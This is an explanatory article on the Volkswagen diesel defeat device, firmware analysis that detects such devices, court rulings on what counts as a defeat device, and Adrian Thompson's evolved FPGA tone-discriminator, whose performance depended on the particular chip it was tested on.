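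On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to CARB and EPA staff that its 2-litre diesels had a defeat device, according to CARB's letter to the company, *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc* (2015). The measurements had made the technical excuses hard to sustain, but may not have been enough on their own to force the admission. According to the Ann Arbor Observer, the company admitted the device only when EPA refused to certify its 2016 diesels for sale. The two regulators made the case public on 18 September, in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

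On 25 September CARB told all manufacturers that it would add new screening tests to the standard cycles. It then tested an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, both with 3-litre engines, on what it called in a letter "non-traditional defeat device screening cycles". This was a cleaner trial of the method because nobody had admitted to cheating with these cars. Both showed the same type of behaviour as the 2-litre cars. The Touareg also failed an ordinary certification test for NOx, so a cheating car does not always pass the test it cheats on. According to CARB, Volkswagen and Audi officials later told the regulators that the issue extended to all their 3-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016.

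### Reading the firmware

Altering the test cycle shows that a car responds to the schedule, but finding out which signal it uses and what it then changes requires reading the firmware, the program and settings stored in the control unit. Domke read the firmware of a second-hand unit he bought on eBay for about €150. He first had to get around the chip's protection against copying its program memory. The code contained no readable text, so he worked outward from messages whose meaning he already knew, such as the steering angle (*A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate*).

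This takes a specialist a long time for each car, so Contag and colleagues automated the search with CurveDiff, a program that examines firmware without running it. Their method relies on Volkswagen's monitor having to look up two curves, which give the lower and upper limits on distance at a given moment. All such look-ups go through one small function in the control unit's operating system, which takes a curve and an $x$ value and returns the matching $y$ value.

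CurveDiff first rewrites the machine code so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes it possible to trace where any number came from and where it goes. It then collects all calls to the look-up function and searches for pairs with these properties:

- Both calls use the same $x$, which in Volkswagen's monitor is the time.
- The two calls use different curves.
- The two results end up in the same expression, typically a check of whether a third number, here the distance travelled, lies between them.

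For each pair, CurveDiff extracts the two curves and compares them with the official test cycles. A cycle is published as speeds, so the program adds these up into distances. It counts a match if the cycle stays between the curves for the first 90% of its length, and ignores the rest because some of Volkswagen's bands close early.

Contag and colleagues ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images. It finished analyzing 924, averaging under two minutes each, and flagged 406. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 926.) The flagged images with known dates are from January 2009 to October 2016, so Volkswagen's repair portal was still supplying software with these curves a year after the admission.

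The 406 are potential defeat devices. In 73 of them every band was disabled, which leaves 333 that could recognise at least one driving profile. Contag and colleagues also checked whether the monitor's signal reached the software for exhaust gas recirculation. It could in at least 268 images, and in 247 of those the settings allowed it to have an effect. These counts don't measure how much NOx the cars emitted. The 44% is also not an estimate of the share of diesels that cheated, because the collection consisted of Volkswagen software and often included several versions for one model.

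A match is strong evidence because, while high emissions have many possible causes, there are few good reasons for engine software to compare a car's journey with the official European and American test cycles.

CurveDiff would miss a plain timer such as the Fiat 500X's, because it involves no curves. Searching for time limits alone would probably produce too many false alarms to pick out the suspicious timers, since control software has many legitimate ones. Contag and colleagues list other things CurveDiff would miss, including monitors that use torque or air pressure and code that spreads the check over several functions. Over-inflating the tyres for a dynamometer test leaves no trace in the software. The researchers suggest tracing which sensors influence the emission controls, but they had not yet built a tool to do this.

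### Why it took so long

The American charges cover cars from model year 2009 onward, so the device was on the road for about six years before the company admitted to it. Regulators checked cars in use during that time, but the American programme, as Thompson and colleagues describe it, put cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles back on a dynamometer for the standard cycles. This check can detect a worn-out catalyst, but a car that recognises the cycles will pass as easily as it did the first time.

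High emissions on the road didn't prove that a car was cheating, because they were common in Europe. ICCT (2015) distinguishes Volkswagen's illegal device from the use of legal loopholes, where a manufacturer follows the letter of the rules but ignores their purpose. Both produce cars that are clean in the laboratory and dirty on the road. Emissions could also rise for physical reasons, since urea systems work poorly in slow traffic, when the exhaust is too cool. A regulator with one bad road result had little basis for choosing among these explanations.

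Examining the software could have settled the question, but regulators were testing the car from outside. Some of the code later turned out to be available on Volkswagen's own maintenance website. "We found evidence of the fraud right there in public view," said Kirill Levchenko, a co-author of the CurveDiff paper, in UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017). Finding the evidence still took people with experience in reverse engineering, who by then knew what they were looking for.

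Volkswagen employees also worked to keep the device hidden. According to DieselNet's summary of the criminal case, engineers explained it to two senior colleagues in July 2012, and both encouraged them to continue concealing it. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction of justice, among other charges, and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. The agreement records that some employees destroyed documents, many of which the company later recovered.

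Regulators already knew about defeat devices. EPA had settled a case over them with Volkswagen in the 1970s and another with makers of heavy truck engines in 1998. A case involving General Motors' Cadillacs came between the two. By 2014, American rules provided for checking heavy trucks' emissions on the road but did not require this for cars.

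## When does the law call a design a defeat device?

Volkswagen's software recognised the test cycle, but many other diesels that pollute heavily on the road have no such function. They recirculate less exhaust in cold weather or under hard acceleration, and the European test included neither condition. Courts have disagreed about whether such cars break the rules. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that a car breaks them if its emission control works worse outside the test. The English High Court held in July 2026 that some part of the design must also sense the test.

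### Two similar definitions

The American definition, in section 86.1803-01 of the Code of Federal Regulations, builds on the term "auxiliary emission control device". This means any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or some other parameter in order to switch or adjust part of the emission control system. It is a defeat device if it makes the system less effective in conditions that one can reasonably expect in normal use. The version that Cockerill quotes in her 2026 judgment has three exceptions:

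- The official test procedure substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.

The first exception does little harm, because extra pollution in conditions that the test includes will count against the car's result.

The EU adopted almost the same wording in 1998 and kept it in Regulation 715/2007, which governs the cars in the European cases. A defeat device under Article 3(10) has four features:

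1. An element of design senses temperature, speed, gear or "any other parameter".
2. It does so "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" some part of the emission control system.
3. It makes the system less effective.
4. This happens in conditions that one can reasonably expect in normal use.

Article 5(2) bans such devices, with exceptions similar to the American ones. The main difference is that its protection exception covers the engine rather than the whole vehicle and adds the words "and for safe operation of the vehicle".

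Neither definition mentions recognising a test. Read literally, "purpose" concerns only the adjustment of the emission controls, so software that reduces exhaust recirculation on a cold morning has the first two features whatever its engineers intended. This reading covers a great many ordinary settings, because every modern diesel adjusts its emission controls according to its sensors. The narrower reading takes the purpose to be doing better in the test, but this requires a reference to the test that the sentence does not contain.

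The ban's history gives the narrow reading some support. Bernd Lange, the member of the European Parliament who proposed it, recalled in 2016 that he had wanted to stop manufacturers from recognising the test cycle, as American truck makers had done. His memory is not entirely reliable, because he also cited American inquiries of 1998 as a reason, but his report dates from March 1997.

The exception for conditions that the test includes suggests that the ban covers more than test recognition. Cockerill remarks that the exception makes sense only if the ban extends to settings that operate outside the test cycle.

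### Thermal windows and the European rulings

The disputed settings include many "thermal windows", calibrations that keep exhaust recirculation at full strength only within a range of temperatures. One Volkswagen engine reduced recirculation, eventually to zero, when the outside air was below 15 °C or above 33 °C, or when the car was at an altitude above 1,000 metres. The laboratory for the European test, the NEDC, has to be between 20 and 30 °C. The window therefore included every temperature allowed in the test, but outdoor temperatures in northern Europe are outside it for much of the year.

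A thermal window can work without detecting whether the car is in a laboratory or on a road. In either place, the car would emit little pollution at 25 °C and much more at 5 °C. Manufacturers also have an engineering reason to use such windows, because cold worsens deposits in the exhaust recirculation system and can make combustion unstable. In 2016 Britain's transport department found temperature-dependent recirculation even in the newest diesel designs, but it found no test recognition like Volkswagen's at other manufacturers.

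The Court of Justice first ruled on defeat devices in December 2020, in a French criminal case known as CLCV. The company was anonymous, but Cockerill infers that the cars were of the same type as the Volkswagens that recognised the test. An expert estimated that keeping the recirculation valve in its test setting on the road would have cut NOx by about half and raised carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide by around 5%. The court held that a device is a defeat device if it detects any parameter of the approval procedure in order to improve emission control during that procedure, even if the improvement sometimes occurs in ordinary driving too.

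The court also read the exceptions strictly. The exception for protecting the engine covers only sudden damage that creates an immediate hazard for the driver. Clogging and ageing don't qualify, because they are a foreseeable part of normal use.

In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the court held that "normal use" means real driving in conditions that are usual in the EU, and that the 15–33 °C thermal window was a defeat device. The recirculation valve, its cooler and the particulate filter did not count as part of the engine, so protecting them did not by itself justify the device. A device that operated for most of the year could not qualify for the exception. A manufacturer also could not claim to need a device if, when the car was approved, another technical solution would have avoided the danger.

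Later that year the court ruled in a case brought by the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe. The case concerned a car that had received an update meant to remove Volkswagen's original device. After the update, recirculation was 100% at 15 °C, 85% between 11 and −9 °C, and zero below that. The court held that even the reduction to 85% was enough to count as a defeat device, and that high development costs did not justify it.

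In 2023 the court held that buyers must be able to claim compensation from a manufacturer that fitted a prohibited device, even if it was only negligent. In 2025 it applied the same rules to devices installed by a software update, and held that official approval of the car doesn't excuse the manufacturer.

### What the English trial was about

About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued many manufacturers in England. The High Court picked five to go first (Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan) and examined 20 of their cars, built between about 2012 and 2017. The owners alleged roughly 40 defeat devices but did not allege that any was a copy of Volkswagen's. They said that about seven recognised the test cycle and that the rest made emission control work well in the test and less well elsewhere.

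The owners argued that a car's emission controls should work outside the test more or less as they do in it, at any temperature from −15 to 40 °C, with exceptions only for starting the engine and for genuine danger. Under this rule, a device that briefly reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10 °C would be illegal. Cockerill thought this would outlaw every, or nearly every, diesel car of the period.

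Both sides accepted that the NOx limits applied only in the official test, and the manufacturers relied heavily on this. For a modern diesel car the limit was 180 milligrams per kilometre under the "Euro 5" standard and 80 under "Euro 6", and no regulation set a limit for driving on the road. Manufacturers also did not have to cut emissions below the test limit, even where technology allowed it.

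The manufacturers also had a reasonable argument for predictable rules. Engineers settle an engine's main features years before anyone buys the car. One of the Nissans had its basic design fixed by the end of 2008, received approval in 2013 and may have reached its buyer in 2017. The regulation's preamble promised manufacturers "long-term, Europe-wide planning security", which is hard to reconcile with an unwritten standard for every temperature and speed. Engineers also had trouble with exhaust gas recirculation. Renault recorded around 6,000 incidents a month affecting its recirculation systems between 2003 and 2007, though not all of them endangered anyone.

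The owners' main argument was the regulation's purpose. Its preamble calls for a considerable reduction in NOx from diesels in order to improve air quality, and Article 4(2) requires manufacturers to limit emissions effectively "under normal conditions of use". A twenty-minute test in a warm room matters only as a proxy for that. Waksman had made a similar point in 2020, when he ruled against Volkswagen. In a passage that NewsChain's *VW refused permission to appeal against High Court ‘defeat devices’ ruling* quotes, he wrote that test-recognising software "destroys the utility of the test". (He was dealing with a car that had a separate mode for the test, so his words don't settle what to do about a thermal window.)

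The owners also argued that the supposed risks of wear seemed to have little practical effect. Manufacturers have to declare how often the particulate filter needs a burn-off and how fast the emission controls age. The owners pointed out that all five manufacturers later issued updates that considerably widened the use of recirculation, without any change in the declared figures.

Cockerill was uncomfortable with both extremes. She said some manufacturers' arguments would almost let them do whatever they liked as long as the car passed the test.

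### The test the judge adopted

According to the High Court's summary, Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense at least one parameter of the test, and that its purpose must be to make emission control work better when it senses a test than in other driving. Worse performance on the road is not enough by itself. The ban therefore excludes a car that is tuned to the test but does not detect it.

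Her definition does cover more than software with a stored test cycle, because the parameter can be a boundary of the test conditions. Before an NEDC test, for example, the car must stand for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30 °C, until its oil and coolant are within 2 °C of the room's temperature, so an engine in a valid test never starts below 18 °C. Software that weakens emission control after colder starts will never do so in the test, and it needs only a thermometer. Running time is another boundary. Cockerill mentions an unnamed manufacturer that reportedly reduced recirculation after 22 minutes, slightly longer than the test.

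A legitimate cold-weather setting can have the same boundary as a defeat device, so the law has to distinguish them by purpose. Cockerill described this purpose as objective. In the two cases where she found against manufacturers, she inferred it largely from how closely the device's operating conditions matched those of the test.

### Why she did not follow the European court

English courts are still bound by Court of Justice decisions made before the Brexit transition ended at the end of 2020. These include *CLCV*, but Cockerill read it as a ruling on a narrow question about a device that plainly recognised the test. *GSMB Invest* came later, so she could choose whether to follow it, and she decided not to for three main reasons.

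One was a factual error. The Austrian court that referred the case had told the Court of Justice that diesels had to pass an emissions test at −7 °C, and the judges took this as confirmation that the limits applied well below 15 °C. The rules exempt diesels from that test, which measures carbon monoxide and unburned fuel, not NOx. Petrol cars taking the test are allowed to emit 15 to 18 times as much of these pollutants as in the ordinary test.

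Her second reason was that the parties in *GSMB Invest* had agreed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres were normal in the EU. The parties in England disputed this and called experts on climate and driving habits. Her third reason was that the European judges had moved from the idea that recirculation should work in normal use to the idea that the emission limits apply in normal use. Both sides in England agreed that this was wrong.

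The error about the cold test looks real, since the regulation expressly exempts diesels. Its importance is less clear, because the European judges used the test to confirm a conclusion they also drew from the duty to limit emissions in normal use, which applies regardless of the test. Cockerill answered that the issues in these cases are so entangled that nobody can assume a mistake affects only one of them. Fountain Court (2026), the barristers' chambers that represented Peugeot-Citroën, adds that she thought the English court had better evidence for deciding what the regulation meant.

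The owners had warned that a separate English interpretation would create a "defeat device Brexit Island". In *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, the law firm Clifford Chance also expects a meaningful divergence between English and EU law.

### Mercedes' coolant setpoint

A car engine warms up faster if its coolant bypasses the radiator at first. In the Mercedes, a wax plug blocked the way to the radiator until the coolant reached 95 °C and the wax melted. Mercedes' software could lower the coolant temperature setpoint, which is the control unit's target temperature. A lower setpoint keeps the engine cooler, which tends to reduce NOx.

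Cockerill found that the software did this only when the outside air, the intake air, the oil and the air pressure were all in ranges that suited the NEDC. It also had a timer whose length depended on the engine's starting temperature. For any starting temperature the test allowed, the timer ran slightly longer than the test.

Mercedes' engineering expert had no credible explanation for this arrangement, and the company's documents did little to explain it. Germany's vehicle authority had also made findings about the device. Cockerill concluded that it was a boundary device that detected the test, and noted that Mercedes had removed it in an update. The High Court's summary dates the update to December 2015. Mercedes disagrees with the finding, and Auto Express' *Carmakers win Dieselgate 2.0* quotes the company as calling its software "justifiable on both technical and legal grounds".

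When a laboratory disabled the device and repeated the official test as closely as it could, NOx did not change materially. In England, a device can evidently count as a defeat device because of its purpose, even if nobody can measure much benefit from it in the sample car. Someone could object that this gives too little weight to the words "reduces the effectiveness".

### Peugeot-Citroën's split injection

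Some older Peugeot and Citroën diesels could split the main fuel injection in two, with a pause between the parts. Cockerill accepted that the split's main purpose was to reduce combustion noise and soot, and that the manufacturer was not merely trying to lower NOx in the test. At first, that seems like a good defence.

The problem with the split was its timing, because the software allowed it only when seven main conditions were met, and all seven coincided with the most demanding phase of the NEDC, in its final "motorway" section. A timer and a ranking of the engine's modes restricted it further. In the road tests, the split mode ran for one second across all the vehicles.

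If the mode was meant to make the engine quieter and less sooty, drivers should have had the benefit more often than that. Cockerill held that the mode worked best in the NEDC and was a cycle recognition device. She also thought the test data in this case established a loss of effectiveness on the road, so the device would have been unlawful on the broader reading too.

### The broader reading, and the difficulty of proof

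Cockerill also set out what she would have decided if worse performance on the road had been enough. A later judgment by Constable, who helps manage the litigation, lists the results for four of the five manufacturers. Brick Court Chambers (2026), another set of barristers, reports which allegations actually succeeded.

| Manufacturer | Sample cars | Alleged devices | Unlawful on her reading | Unlawful on the broader reading |
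|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Ford | 6 | not listed | 0 | not listed |

The High Court's summary, unlike Constable's list, implies that at least one Ford device would have been unlawful too. The owners calculated that under the broader reading they would have won on 12 of the 20 cars instead of three.

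The choice of definition mattered a great deal, but most of the allegations would have failed anyway, partly because Cockerill defined "normal" driving narrowly. She limited it to temperatures of 3 to 30 °C, altitudes up to about 600 metres, and up to 95% of the engine's range of torque and speed. A German court had put the temperature range at −15 to 40 °C. Even her range would not have cleared Volkswagen's old temperature window, which began to reduce recirculation at 15 °C.

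The other obstacle was proving that a given setting made emission control less effective. Cockerill put the burden of proof on the owners and held that reading the software would usually not be enough without test data. The data were hard to interpret because two runs of the same test on the same rollers can easily differ by 10%. If a setting adds 8% to a car's NOx, comparing one run with it and one without may show no increase, or even a decrease. Averaging many runs would help, but the timetable left little time for repeats.

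The cars were also old, and some of the recording tools failed. All of the road tests ran in April and May, at average temperatures of about 11 to 13 °C, so they provide little evidence about a setting that acts near freezing. Laboratories ran some tests in chambers between −5 and 5 °C. Some of the disputed settings never operated in any test. For several others, no test separated their effect on tailpipe NOx from everything else the engine was doing. The parties tried various ways to isolate the effects, but Cockerill found none entirely satisfactory.

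Courts in the EU have required less. The Court of Justice treated a 15% cut in recirculation as sufficient, and a German administrative court held that any increase in the NOx leaving the engine counts. An expert can often establish a cut in recirculation from the calibration alone. The English approach better protects a manufacturer whose setting looks bad on paper but does no harm on the road. It also makes small effects nearly impossible to prove, even though they may add up to a lot of pollution across a million cars.

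### Appeals and compensation

The owners' lawyers argue that the definition is too narrow and conflicts with European authority, and they want an appeal court to re-examine some of the technical evidence (Solicitors Journal, *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling*, 2026). On 8 October the High Court refused them permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). They can still ask the Court of Appeal for permission, and they say they intend to (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). Mercedes and Stellantis, the parent company of Peugeot-Citroën, said after the July judgment that they were also considering appeals.

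Cockerill agreed with the owners on one general point, that a buyer can sue a manufacturer for damages over a prohibited device, although the regulation is mainly a matter between manufacturers and public authorities. She did not accept that such a device automatically puts the seller in breach of contract.

A trial on compensation was due to begin on 26 October 2026. The owners asked the court to postpone it until after any appeal, and most of the manufacturers agreed. Constable put it on hold for the other manufacturers but kept it for Mercedes, which faces about 450,000 claimants. The owners had earlier outlined a case that each car was worth far less when bought than a compliant one. They expected manufacturers to reply that updates had removed the devices and that buyers had the use of their cars throughout. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes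 has told a London court that motorists suffered no loss.

The car owners, who lost in July, may have to pay legal costs before they receive any compensation. The manufacturers are asking for more than £120 million in interim costs, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*, and the owners have warned that their insurance might not cover that amount.

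## Why did an evolved circuit depend on the chip it was tested on?

An evolutionary search selects designs only by their score, but it can still produce one that depends on the test setup. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex (not the Thompson who tested diesels in California) used such a search to design an electronic circuit, scoring every candidate on the same chip. The final circuit worked almost perfectly on that chip but less well on another chip of the same type.

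The search could use any electrical property of the chip that raised the score, and some of those properties differ from one chip to the next. Engineers normally follow rules that keep such differences from affecting how a circuit works, but Thompson left those rules out on purpose.

### How digital design hides the physics

Most chips leave the factory with a fixed circuit. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) instead has a grid of logic blocks and a network of connections between them. Users download a set of bits that determines what each block does and how the blocks connect, as *Reconfigurable Electronic Platforms* explains. A different set of bits turns the same chip into a different circuit.

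The blocks work as logic gates, which take in ones and zeros and output a one or a zero. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The ones and zeros are voltages (5 volts and 0 volts in Thompson's chip). A gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that almost any input drives its output fully high or fully low. But the output takes a few billionths of a second to change, and during that time it passes through voltages that are neither 1 nor 0. The exact delay depends on the temperature and on small manufacturing differences between chips.

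Digital designers make sure a gate's exact delay doesn't matter. Suppose a gate needs 4 nanoseconds on one chip and 5 on another. A circuit that waits 20 nanoseconds before using the result gets the same answer on both. Most digital circuits time this wait with a clock, a signal that ticks at regular intervals. They store new values only on a tick, after the gates have had time to settle.

Another rule restricts feedback, where a gate's output returns to its own input. If a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 has its output connected directly to its input, the output keeps flipping at a rate that depends on the gate's delay. A delay of 5 nanoseconds gives 100 million cycles per second, and a delay of 4 gives 125 million. Two chips of the same type would behave differently because their delays differ. Designers therefore let feedback act only at set moments, such as clock ticks.

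An engineer can treat a circuit that obeys these rules as pure logic and expect it to work on every chip of its type. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands describe strict synchronisation to a clock as a constraint that designers add to make hardware easy to analyse. An evolutionary search needs only a score, so it can do without the clock. They add that simulating the detailed physics may take as long as real trials or may not be feasible at all, which is a good reason to score candidates on a real chip.

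### The task and the search

Thompson wondered whether evolution would do anything new with real hardware without the limits human designers work within, according to swisswuff.ch's *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a repost of a magazine feature. He used a Xilinx XC6216 FPGA, which has 64 × 64 cells, and gave the search a 10 × 10 corner. Thompson explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that each of the 100 cells could compute any logical function of two inputs, exchange signals with its four neighbours, and pass signals straight through. Eighteen bits set each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete candidate. No string could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

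The circuit had to distinguish two tones, one at 1 kHz (1,000 cycles per second) and one at 10 kHz. Both were square waves, which alternate between high and low. It had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Such a circuit could decode data sent over a telephone line as two tones, though Thompson meant it mainly as a first step towards harder problems.

Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no components outside the chip. With a clock, the task would be trivial, because the circuit could count ticks during each cycle of the tone. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. The search had to arrange 100 of these cells to measure such a slow signal, which Thompson reports many people thought was impossible.

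The search went through these steps:

1. It generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, tested the resulting circuit for five seconds and gave it a score.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. It bred the other 49 from parents that it chose by rank, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one. With a probability of 70% it combined parts of two parents, and it then flipped an average of 2.7 bits at random.
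5. It went back to step 2 with the new generation.

Each five-second test consisted of ten half-second tones, five of each frequency. An instrument called an integrator added up the circuit's output voltage over each tone. Let $i_t$ be its reading at the end of tone $t$, $S_1$ the five tones at 1 kHz and $S_{10}$ the five at 10 kHz. The fitness function was

$$F = A\,\Bigl|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\Bigr|,$$

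where $A$ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. In words, a circuit scored well if its average output during one tone was far from its average output during the other. The vertical bars remove the sign, so it didn't matter which tone gave the high output.

Thompson set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ about 0.7% apart because his integrator responded slightly differently to the two tones. With equal constants, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small positive score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. He adjusted the constants until copying scored zero, which removed one way to score by exploiting the measuring equipment.

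Thompson also reshuffled the ten tones for every test. With a fixed order, a circuit might have scored well by following the order instead of responding to the tones, much as the simulated creatures learned a fixed alternation of food and poison.

The search failed with an earlier version of the score, which was based only on whether the output counted as a logical 1 or 0. A random circuit is far from solving the task, so the score has to reward very small improvements.

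Testing a generation of 50 circuits took a little over four minutes, and 5,000 generations required about 250,000 tests. The experiment lasted two to three weeks, and Thompson worked on another project while it ran.

### From a constant output to a working circuit

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit basically copied its input, but added a ripple too fast for the chip's logic to produce by normal switching. By generation 650, the output stayed high for most of the slow tone but still copied the fast one.

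Around generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find absurd. By generation 2,800 the circuit had switched to a low output for the slow tone and a high one for the fast tone. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect in photographs of the oscilloscope screen, though rare spikes persisted until around generation 4,100. About a thousand more generations brought no visible change.

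The odd waveforms make sense if the gates are treated as amplifiers. The score required a clean digital signal only at the output, so the cells inside the circuit didn't have to behave digitally. With no clock and with feedback loops throughout, the cells could also influence each other through intermediate voltages and exact delays.

### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells affected the output, Thompson first traced every path through the cells and wires that could lead to it. About half of the cells and wires were not on any such path, so in principle they could have no effect.

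He then tested this with a program that picked a cell at random, "clamped" it (fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1) and measured the score again. The program released the cell if the score fell and left it clamped otherwise, then moved on to another. Some cells in one corner had effects that were noticeable in combination but too small for the program to detect individually, so Thompson checked these by watching the oscilloscope himself for several minutes at a time.

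This left 32 cells that he could not clamp without harming performance. A few of them, which he shaded grey in his diagram, had no path to the output. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as stray pulses in the output or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, although the result it computed went nowhere. (Two signals that the circuit did use passed straight through that cell.)

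Thompson concluded that the grey cells influenced their neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. He suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire induces a small voltage in another.

### Heat, cold and a move across the chip

During the search, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz, a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, and rapid pulses in between. So it could distinguish more than the two exact tones used in the search, both of which were well outside the range that produced pulses.

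For his other measurements, Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

| Case temperature | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | mostly 0 V, brief pulses to 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 31.2 °C | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |
| 43.0 °C | steady 0 V | mostly 5 V, brief pulses to 0 V |

Heat moved the uncertain region towards higher frequencies and cold moved it towards lower ones. The circuit has no clock, so its timing depends only on the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. By contrast, a normal digital circuit typically works unchanged until it nears its thermal limit, then fails abruptly.

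Thompson argued that nobody could reasonably expect the circuit to work over a wider temperature range, because it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that candidates were exposed to during the search. That is a fair defense of the search, but a commercial circuit would still need to work at lower temperatures.

Temperature had varied during the search, but every circuit had been tested in the same 10 × 10 region of the chip. To see how much the region mattered, Thompson loaded the final population of 50 onto a different one on the same chip. The best circuit's fitness fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness. Thompson let the search continue there, and after 100 more generations (about seven hours of testing) it had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the best circuit again got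 worse, but another one worked perfectly.

The two regions have the same design, so the 7% must come from differences that the design does not specify. The particular patch of silicon was part of the test setup, and it supplied part of the circuit's function. To remedy this, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

### A circuit that times a pulse while idle

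In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a closer analysis of the circuit. They reported that it performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip, but did not say by how much. They made considerable progress in working out how the circuit measured time, but did not fully explain it.

They began by drawing the circuit as if all its cells were ordinary logic gates. The diagram showed three parts, A, B and C, with part C producing the output. It contained several uncontrolled feedback loops. But whenever the input went high, gates such as ANDs blocked every loop in parts A and B, because a 0 at one input of an AND gate fixes its output at 0 regardless of the other. Within about 20 nanoseconds, both parts settled into a fixed state and stayed there until the input went low. Part C could in principle have kept oscillating, but measurements showed that it was static too.

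The output changed only immediately after the input went low, and its value depended on how long the input had been high. A high pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. The search had never tested the circuit on a single pulse, but the circuit still reached the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the end of one.

This is very strange. The circuit distinguished a long pulse from a short one, yet it appeared to do nothing for nearly all of the pulse. Thompson and Layzell found that hard to believe themselves, and they looked for hidden activity in several ways:

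- They measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change. During the pulse it returned to its resting level.
- They connected internal signals, one at a time, to an external pin. This sometimes disturbed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they managed to observe at least one signal from each loop while the circuit was still working. None showed any activity during the pulse.
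- They built a detector out of two spare cells to catch pulses too short to show up at the pin, and it caught none.

Next they simulated the circuit on a computer. The simulation never distinguished the tones, although they varied its delays and stray capacitances (unintended stores of electric charge) extensively. They then built the circuit from separate small chips, copying how the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version didn't work either. The timing evidently relied on something in the FPGA that was missing from both the diagram and the models.

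Thompson and Layzell also examined the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length, whereas its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutation that separated them changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored.

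The researchers concluded that the length of the pulse somehow alters part A's starting state when the pulse ends. They guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it. They did rule out hidden circuit activity and slow temperature changes from the chip's own heat.

They understood the second part well enough to model it. Part A oscillates briefly after the pulse, and the first 100 nanoseconds or so of this oscillation depend on the starting state. Parts B and C turn this small difference into a steady high or low output, and the delays on the connections from A to B and C are crucial.

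This also accounts for the grey cells, which all lie on or next to the path of those signals. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in their simulation, the effect was similar to interfering with the grey cells. The grey cells therefore fine-tune some very sensitive delays. How a neighbouring cell shifts a delay is less clear, and both of Thompson's original suggestions remain possible.

The circuit measures time using a small physical effect that no designer specified, and its output depends on differences of a few nanoseconds between signals. The effect and the timing differences probably vary from chip to chip, so the circuit's dependence on its chip is not very surprising. Digital design rules would have excluded both, because they let designers use a signal only after it has settled.

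### What the popular version gets wrong

The circuit's performance dropped by about 7% when it was moved to another region of the same chip, and it performed worse on another chip. Popular accounts often overstate this by claiming that the circuit worked only on the chip where it evolved. The population of 50 also contained a circuit that was nearly perfect in the new region, so not all of the designs needed the original region.

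Retellings also make the unconnected cells sound more important than they were. *On the Origin of Circuits*, by the software developer sowbug (2012), quotes an account in which the circuit used 37 gates and could no longer distinguish the tones when Thompson disabled any one of five disconnected cells. Thompson counted 32 cells, and he and Layzell saw only occasional false outputs for most of the grey ones. The same account makes a more cautious claim about other chips, that the circuit did not work "reliably" on them.

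The circuit worked across a range of about 10 degrees, and at the two temperatures Thompson tested outside that range, its output was still right most of the time. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, which is roughly but not strictly true.

### Repeats on newer chips

For years, few researchers could repeat the experiment because Xilinx had discontinued its XC6200 series and other manufacturers did not publish what each configuration bit in their FPGAs did. Without that information, a search could not change the bits in a controlled way. This obstacle was removed for one cheap family of FPGAs, the Lattice iCE40, when the volunteers of Project IceStorm worked out its configuration format.

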